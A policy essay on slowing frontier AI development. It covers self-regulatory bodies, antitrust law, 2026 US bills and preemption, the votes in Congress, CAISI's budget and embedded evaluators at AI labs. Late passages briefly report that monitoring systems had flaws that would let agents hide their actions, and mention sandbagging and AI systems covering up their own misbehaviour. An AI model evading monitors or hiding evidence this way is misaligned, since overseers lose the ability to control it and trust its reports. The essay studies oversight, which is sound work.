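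The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. By then, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. The article also describes a board with a majority of independent experts.

FINRA works because the law backs it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals. The electricity grid has a similar body, although Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate to such bodies, which would explain why the SEC was going to oversee the AI one. Power companies set up a voluntary reliability council in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States. In 2003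 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and in 2005 Congress made the council's standards enforceable under a federal energy regulator. The grid therefore followed the path from voluntary to mandatory that Hassabis describes, but only after 37 years and a second major blackout.

In September the developers dropped government oversight, the part that makes FINRA work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning to launch their own body without it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

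*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, makes the best case for self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which their experts inspect one another's plants. The article credits the institute with making the industry safer and more profitable, and argues that only the industry had enough people who knew what to look for. Its author sits on the institute's advisory board.

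But the nuclear institute has always had the NRC's backing. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute complained privately about management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's leaders then had to listen. The article concedes that AI lacks this backing, because the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly.

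In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) criticises the September accord for letting the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He and Blair Levin warn in a 2024 Brookings essay, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, of a race to the bottom unless enforceable standards apply to everyone. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, argues in an opinion article that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. She wants an independent public institution, and thinks a slowdown called by the government would attract less suspicion than one called by the industry.

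Their objection applies most strongly to setting the cap. Developers know more than anyone about how to test a model, and sharing that knowledge does little harm. But deciding whether a 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe is acceptable takes no special knowledge of AI, and the people who would bear the risk have no seat on the developers' boards.

The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can hand over to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for everyone else in the industry. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that ordered a developer to halt a training run would probably have to wait for a government agency to review the order, and a risk cap might not leave time for that.

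### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

If three developers agreed that each would use no more than 5 per cent of its compute for capability research, they could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals simply agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without considering whether they had a good reason. Ramos raises this problem. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

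A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions.

Judges have reason to be suspicious when companies agree to slow development. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case. Companies can reach very similar agreements whether they want time to make a product safe or want to avoid the expense of improving it.

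The developers could make the unusual argument that their agreement would restrict competition over future models but, under the 70/25/5 split, would give customers more of the existing ones. A judge might therefore weigh its benefits against its harms instead of condemning it outright. But no court has decided such a case, and a company's lawyers would not want to defend the first one.

Antitrust law still lets a developer slow down alone, publish its safety research and admit evaluators. Rivals can usually agree on how to test a model, provided they don't use the test against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers lost a case over this kind of misuse in 1982. Volunteers on one of its committees, including an employee of a leading manufacturer, had issued an interpretation of its boiler code that the manufacturer used to drive customers away from a smaller rival.

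A friendly administration can't remove the developers' antitrust risk. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and could promise that his agency won't sue. But state attorneys general and private companies can also sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The developers would be safer if a statute ordered the slowdown, or if they used the Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements. Close government supervision would also help, since the Supreme Court has shielded stock-exchange rules from antitrust suits where the SEC had the power to review them. By leaving the government out of their new body, the developers have given up that protection for the function that matters most to pacing.

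### Dividing the work

| | CAISI in Commerce | NSA | New regulator | Licensed verifiers | Developers' body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good but thin | Strong on hacking | Has to recruit it | Potentially strong, but few firms qualify | Strongest |
| Speed | Could start now | Already testing models | A year or more to open | Slow to license, quick afterwards | Could open in early 2027 |
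| Legal independence | Weak: no statute | Weak: the president can fire the director | Strongest on paper | Fair, if developers don't choose them | None from its funders |
| Secrecy | Can publish, but has stopped | Classified by default | Congress decides | Bound by contracts | No duty to publish |
| Conflict of interest | Promotes AI exports | Wants hacking tools | Little reason to lift a cap | Wants repeat business | Members sell the models |

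The six powers need not all go to one host. Nguyen and colleagues would split the work of a standards body into three parts with separate funding. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Their design covers testing, but a similar split would suit a cap. A public regulator could set the cap, grant exceptions, issue stop orders, impose fines and assign verifiers to do the daily inspection. The NSA could advise on classified threats, and the developers' body could work on test methods and share lessons from accidents.

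This arrangement would create gaps because each participant could assume that another had noticed a problem. The regulator would need the right to send its own staff into any company without waiting for a verifier's report.

An independent agency would also need time to set up, but building on existing staff could save some of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened about three months after Congress passed the law creating it, because it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff. Congress could build up CAISI within the Commerce Department now, give it its own statute and head, and set a date for moving it out. The date would have to be in the law, since a commerce secretary who controlled the cap would have little reason to give up that control.

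## Writing the law and getting it passed

Only a statute can fix a date like that, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed one. It did have drafts to work from, and five texts from 2026 show how far lawmakers, an advocacy group and one developer's chief executive were willing to go.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing it. It ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and much of it dealt with jobs and education. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier safety as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress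 on any subject. The haste shows in the bill's repeated references to lettered subsections of a section that numbers its definitions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Amodei's second pacing essay, from 30 November, outlines five legislative principles.

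| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill | ARI blueprint | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Anyone training above 10^26 operations, with two heavier tiers | Anyone training at or above 10^25 operations | Developers at 10^26 operations that spend $100 million a year on training | Frontier developers |
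| Who decides | CAISI | Commerce secretary and a new under secretary | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A regulator, possibly Commerce | A qualified agency such as CAISI |
| Reach before release | Disclosure of plans for internal use | Training and internal use, in an emergency | Training, at once | Training and internal use | Training and internal use |
| Stop order | None | Yes | A general pause, then approval before release | Yes, for 72 hours unless officials go to court | Yes |
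| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying a stop order | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Statutory, with no figures | Ordinary liability continues |
| State laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks three kinds of rule indefinitely | Sponsors' summary mentions no effect | Stricter state laws survive | Stricter state laws survive in most areas |
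| Cap on development | No | No | Yes | No, but a regulator could write one | Yes, a short age limit |

### Which texts would slow anyone down

The Sanders–Casar bill has the strongest cap. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version, H.R. 10538, would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or releasing one still in development, until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then file plans before building a model and need the department's approval to release it. The ban on superintelligence would remain in place.

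This is close to the AI Futures Project's temporary pause, but it also bans modifying models and has no end date. The ban would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the law made an exception. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts in the department empty, while one who disliked it could declare a skeleton staff complete and issue minimal rules.

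The definitions are a bigger problem. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that some models on sale already meet the first test. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, which according to Roll Call include deceiving people and helping to design biological weapons. Amodei thinks current models can deceive, and IFP found that existing ones can design working viral genomes. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a judge who read it literally might take several current products off the market.

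Amodei's cap is much milder, though officials could also block dangerous models. Under the cap, a new model could not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days. Zvi Mowshowitz lists Amodei's first three principles as audited risk assessments, outside testing, and embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. These would give officials much of the information they need to use the other powers.

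The FRONTIER Act allows stop orders but sets no cap. Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The secretary can follow it with a 90-day order, which he can renew any number of times if he makes a fresh finding each time.

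To use this power for a general pause, the secretary would have to make findings about each company's models one by one, and faster research is not among the listed harms. Still, the power may be wider than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition requires the chance to exist today, but the disaster could be years away. On that reading, the secretary could stop almost any frontier training run if they believed the AI Futures Project's estimates, but would never have to issue an order if they didn't.

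The routine part of the bill is weaker than it looks. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If the verifier found the precautions inadequate, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them, and the verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on that response. As written, a company that met these deadlines, followed its own published safety framework and rejected the verifier's advice would not owe a fine, although the regulations might add a duty to comply. The verifier's only remaining recourse would be to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours.

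Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned section 8. A president could therefore no longer use the Defense Production Act to improvise an emergency pause on that ground. If Congress later passed a cap, it would need to mention section 8 for the cap to authorise such restrictions.

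ARI's blueprint would give a regulator most of what it needs to write a cap, though it doesn't contain one. Developers would have to publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk, including automated AI R&D, and the regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks. Each framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or release. If there were a dispute over whether a precaution was adequate, the blueprint would require work to stop until it was settled. The regulator could therefore require a company to slow down once AI does a certain share of its research.

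ARI also has the best plan for finding out when that happens. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, including the share of compute doing autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a person checks. They would have to report a major change within four business days. IFP would collect much the same information, but only from companies that volunteered it. The weakness of ARI's plan is speed. If capabilities jumped every week, as IFP fears they could, quarterly reports would be out of date, and the four-day rule depends on the company noticing the change and admitting it.

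The Great American AI Act draft would regulate developers only through disclosure and auditing. Developers would publish their safety frameworks, licensed verifiers would check them, and companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents, compared with 72 hours in the July bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists no stop order. The draft would also write CAISI into law and protect whistleblowers, on whom a regulator without inspectors would have to rely. The July bill dropped both provisions. The essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the July bill for creating its under secretary in a single line of the definitions.

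Other bills fall between these. Republican Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, S. 2938, would forbid releasing an advanced system unless its developer had taken part in federal testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki. It would not restrict research. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to bar models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, according to the same survey. That bill would directly target automated AI R&D but has not been introduced.

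### Who would have to obey

A company could spend $5 billion on development in three years, train a model well above 10^26 operations, and sell nothing because it uses the model only for its own research. IFP worries about this kind of secretive developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not have to publish a framework or admit auditors, because both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. Over three years, the lower tier requires $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, and the upper requires $5 billion and $10 billion. The June draft's main duties also depend on revenue. Commerce could still issue a stop order against the company under the FRONTIER Act, but would know little about it beyond its incident reports. ARI's test would cover the company because it counts only compute and spending.

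Thresholds also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its thresholds but never lower them. But the bill also requires that official to consider more efficient algorithms, which make dangerous models cheaper to train and are therefore a reason to lower the thresholds. ARI would have the regulator adjust its compute figure in either direction and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. The Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the others, and the secretary of the new department would adjust it every year. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a model poses systemic risk.

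Fines would hurt larger companies less. A developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier, spending $10 billion over three years, would pay $365 million a year for one continuing violation, about a ninth of its annual development budget. Defying a stop order would cost it $3.65 billion a year, more than that entire budget. A company that spends several times as much might regard the smaller fine as a cost of doing business. The threat of ten years in prison for wilfully defying an order is the same whatever the company's size.

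### State laws as the bargaining chip

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Developers want it because it spares them from following different rules in different states, and it is the main thing Congress can offer them in return for regulation. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked for broad preemption and no new regulator, according to a Roll Call report reposted in prorevnews' *Trump regime seeking preemption of state artificial intelligence laws* (2026).

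Preempting state AI rules without regulating AI federally has little support in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Amodei, who publicly opposed the moratorium, wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. In June he had accepted preemption if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. ARI would let a company satisfy a state rule by obeying a federal one only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

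The June Obernolte–Trahan draft would displace state laws aimed at AI development in general, but only for three years. Their July bill has no time limit, but it covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. The bill itself would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and a court would have to decide whether a duty already in force is new.

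A state compute cap is not on the July bill's list, so California could perhaps pass one. But the state could not make developers admit an outside auditor or disclose, for the purpose of assessing catastrophic risk, how they trained a model. It might therefore be unable to check whether developers obeyed the cap. This matters because some people see California as the fallback, including Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who wants the state to act at once as a stopgap until Congress can.

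### The votes in the new Congress

Every bill described here dies when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats by Wiblin's count. A majority can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans if they all voted together. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives with full attendance. By Wiblin's count, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to reach that.

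Four Republican votes in the Senate look within reach. Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have all pushed for action, and Ted Cruz, the outgoing chair of the Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. Getting eleven Republican votes for anything that resembles a cap is much harder. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and the electricity costs of data centres, which shows that a large bipartisan majority will act on AI's side effects, but slowing the technology is a different request. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised Sanders and Casar for raising the subject, did not endorse their ban.

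Trump has said he opposes robust regulation, so he would probably veto a standalone cap. Of the five texts, the FRONTIER Act seems the most likely to avoid a veto. It leaves out a cap, puts the powers in an existing department, overrides some state laws, and gives his commerce secretary a lawful version of a tool that the secretary used in June without clear authority.

One way round this is to attach measures to must-pass bills, which fund the government and authorise the military each year. A president who vetoes one risks a shutdown or a gap in defence policy. Wiblin thinks the most obvious thing to attach is money for CAISI. He also sees large majorities for making companies protect their models from theft, and possibly for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring kill switches. Most of these measures would help a pacing body but would not create one. Negotiators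 tend to drop anything that might sink a must-pass bill, so a contested cap would be hard to pass this way.

Congress has overridden a Trump veto once, after he rejected the defence bill in December 2020. Both chambers voted to override within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But members were defending the whole bill, and his objections concerned other matters, such as the legal protection of social media companies and the names of military bases.

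House Democrats have many plans but no agreed bill. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and the superintelligence ban at the top of the agenda on the first day, while Lieu and Khanna have their own bills. The platform of incoming member Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, calls for independently verified safety standards with fines, which is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Ansari's pause. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas should go into a final bill or whether to preempt state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

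### Committees and the case for a commission

Bills go first to committees, and several can claim jurisdiction over AI. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and also to Science, Space and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill went to Oversight in the House and Commerce in the Senate. Each committee can delay a bill or rewrite the part under its jurisdiction.

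Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper took up the idea in November, writing to both candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen supported it. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chair, wanted to see the specifics, and Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The Senate had not decided by 4 December.

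A select committee helps only if it can send a bill to the floor, because one that could only hold hearings would add a step. In June 2002 the House set up a select committee to merge the work of a dozen committees on a new Department of Homeland Security, and passed the resulting bill about five weeks later.

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues for a committee of both chambers on automated AI R&D. In 2011, Congress gave a joint committee unusual power by promising that any plan it produced to cut the deficit would get a vote in each chamber without amendments or a filibuster. The committee's six Democrats and six Republicans could not agree on a plan. Congress could offer an AI committee the same fast track, but doing so would need 60 Senate votes, and the president could still veto the committee's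 bill.

Unlike these committees, a congressional commission includes outside experts, usually alongside some sitting members of Congress, and works for a year or two on one question. The best argument for one is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in August 2018 to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks, and which included four serving lawmakers. It published its report in March 2020 with draft statutory language, and Congress put many of the recommendations, including a new National Cyber Director, into the defence bill that it passed over Trump's veto. A pacing commission, with members of both parties taking part, could work on questions that the July bill did not cover thoroughly enough, such as how to define when a model has finished training or what counts as AI research.

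Congress could also work in public. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in which technology executives briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, think the bills that followed failed partly because of this secrecy, which left the press and the public unable to understand the proposals. They point to the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings on far more sensitive material. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Both explanations could be true, and nobody can say how much public hearings would have changed.

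The objection to a commission is that it takes too long. The Solarium Commission took 19 months to report, and its main proposals became law almost ten months after that. On that schedule, a commission starting in January 2027 would lead to a law in the middle of 2029. Opponents of a cap might well vote for a commission to avoid acting. A commission makes more sense if Congress gives it about six months and keeps working on a narrower bill in the meantime.

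### How long earlier crises took

Three laws show how quickly Congress can create a new body after a crisis. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom and created a board to police auditors. The Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

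| | Crisis | Law signed | Body working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | 11 September 2001 | 19 November 2001 | 19 November 2002, with federal screeners at more than 400 airports | 14 months |
| Audit board (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 2 December 2001, Enron's bankruptcy | 30 July 2002 | 25 April 2003, when the SEC declared it ready | 17 months |
| Consumer bureau (Dodd-Frank) | 15 September 2008, Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy | 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2011 | 34 months |

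If the new Congress treated its first day in January 2027 as the start of the crisis and moved at the TSA's pace, it would have a law in March 2027 and a working body in March 2028. At the pace of Sarbanes-Oxley, it would have the law at the end of August 2027 and the body in May 2028. At Dodd-Frank's pace, it would have the law in November 2028 and the body a year later.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They expect AI to fully automate coding before then. If they are right, even a body built as fast as the TSA would open too late to supervise the start of automated research, though it might still be open for much of the group's 18-month danger period. METR's later date of 2032 would leave enough time for a process as slow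 as Dodd-Frank.

The historical dates probably make the prospects for a pacing body look better than they are. In each case the president wanted a law, and the disaster had already hurt millions of people or killed thousands. All three efforts also succeeded. A cap on greenhouse gas emissions is a closer parallel to a cap on AI than airport screening is. The House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

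Sarbanes-Oxley also shows how a bill drafted in advance can pass quickly after a shock. Congress had worked on it for months after Enron collapsed, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its version on 18 June 2002. A week later WorldCom admitted to a fraud of nearly $4 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July. Wiblin expects only another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, would change Trump's mind or produce a veto-proof majority. He wants people to draft good legislation before then, since lawmakers who take an interest only after the shock will know less about AI than those who work on it now.

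Drafting choices can also save time after the law passes. If the FRONTIER Act became law at the end of August 2027, its main rules would be due six months later, and large developers would publish their frameworks by August 2028. Assessments of the largest developers would start a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier able to do them, so probably in 2029. But section 8 needs no rulemaking, so the commerce secretary could issue a stop order on the day the president signed the bill.

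A cap could take effect just as quickly if Congress wrote the first version into the statute and left only later changes to an agency. The Sanders–Casar pause works this way. Amodei's waiting period could too, because a 90-day period needs no rulemaking, although Congress would have to define when training ends. Compute minimums could start with fixed percentages, as long as someone was ready to check the records. A risk cap could not start this way, because there would be no number to enforce until assessors produced one.

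## Staffing the body and getting its inspectors inside

Even a cap that takes effect the day the president signs it needs people to check compliance. CAISI is the closest thing the government has to a team for this, and it is small. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it had about $15 million, of which $10 million came from Congress and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The loan's term has now ended.

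### What the money buys

IFP would give CAISI 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. It budgets about $350,000 per post, which covers a salary of $195,200 and the other costs of employing someone. That comes to $64.4 million for all 184, and overheads of 10 per cent raise it to $70.8 million. Outside contracts add 10 per cent of the $70.8 million and compute adds 8 per cent, for a total of about $84 million.

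This works out at roughly $456,000 a post. At that price, the budgets on offer would pay for offices of very different sizes.

| Annual budget | Source | Posts it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
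| $84 million | IFP | 184 |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 219 |

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, some lawmakers wanted to put more than $20 million in the House bill, but a procedural rule kept them to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Even the draft act would only authorize its $100 million, and a separate appropriations bill would have to provide the money.

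CAISI's better-funded British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has more than three times its staff. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the difference is about what one would expect from their budgets.

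Established regulators are much bigger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff and a budget of a little under $1 billion in 2024, when it oversaw 94 power reactors. A pacing body would have far fewer companies to watch, so the number of inspectors per company is a better guide to its staffing needs. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. Teams of that size at five AI developers would total about 325 people.

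IFP estimated the cost of an office that tests models and writes standards, as CAISI does now. It considers 184 staff a minimum and expects that managing a response to automated AI R&D would take substantially more. The compute budget of about $5.7 million also looks small. Testing a model costs little compared with training one, so Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expects the shortage of experts to matter more. But the extra training that can expose sandbagging costs much more than an ordinary test.

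### A deadline and a small office

OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block anything, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that such a review binds a company only to the extent that CAISI can finish it in time.

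A small calculation shows the effect. Its inputs are assumptions:

- Five developers submit models, which is Khan's rough count of frontier labs.
- Each submits four models a year that need a full review.
- A review takes 12 person-months. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, is putting six people into OpenAI for four months to write two reports, so this is the effort behind one of them.
- The deadline is 30 days, as in Trump's voluntary order, and reviewers do nothing else.

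The 20 reviews a year would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. IFP's plan includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running tests, enough for about 39 people. Based on annual totals, the office would have almost twice as many reviewers as it needs.

If all five developers submitted a model in the same month, the reviews would take 60 person-months. The 39 reviewers could finish three that month, and two models would be released unreviewed. An office with 20 reviewers, enough for the average month, would finish one. If each review took 24 person-months, the size of Apollo's whole assignment, even the 39 would finish only one of the five.

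Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the workload or replacing automatic permission with a fixed-length extension. In the example, a one-month extension would let the 39 reviewers finish the other two models and take on one more. It would delay two developers by a month at no cost to the government, so a short extension seems better than hiring enough reviewers for the busiest month.

AI tools could cut the hours a lot, since much of a review is running tests and reading transcripts. But the reviewers would then rely on models made by the companies they were reviewing, and METR's *Updates* include an October warning that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

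### What evaluators have seen so far

Most caps need continuous checks, and embedded evaluators are the closest precedent. METR has had the deepest access so far. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

The terms have varied since then. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person to OpenAI in the summer, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

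| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some staff, always with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | Tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
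| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Without prior approval | Two reports |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose what | Limited to areas such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture; METR can describe and dispute the cuts | OpenAI can cut confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI gives each group what its evaluation needs, and an evaluator with a narrow assignment is unlikely to find problems outside it.

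Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, which would make evaluators' interviews less useful.

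On one of these visits, in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The pair at OpenAI also found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. One or two people found this much in three weeks, so a larger team would probably find more.

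METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism of the argument does not mean METR thought the risk was high.

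The October review, which covered a later report on misaligned models, better shows why inside access matters. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk, which is a serious limitation for any risk cap that relies on such reviews.

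METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October, which is directly relevant to pacing. Otherwise, the evaluators have mostly studied models and safeguards. The reported terms do not mention chip counts or customer contracts, which an auditor would need to check compute minimums.

### Access that a company cannot withdraw

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but METR is there only because Anthropic allows it, while bank examiners have a legal right to enter. Federal law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for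 up to five years. A bank can also show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to keep it from others, while Anthropic can cut such material from METR's reports.

Like METR, CAISI has no right of entry. Under agreements that NIST (2026) announced in May, developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure what the models can do at their most dangerous. This access is valuable but voluntary, and a company with something to hide could stop providing it.

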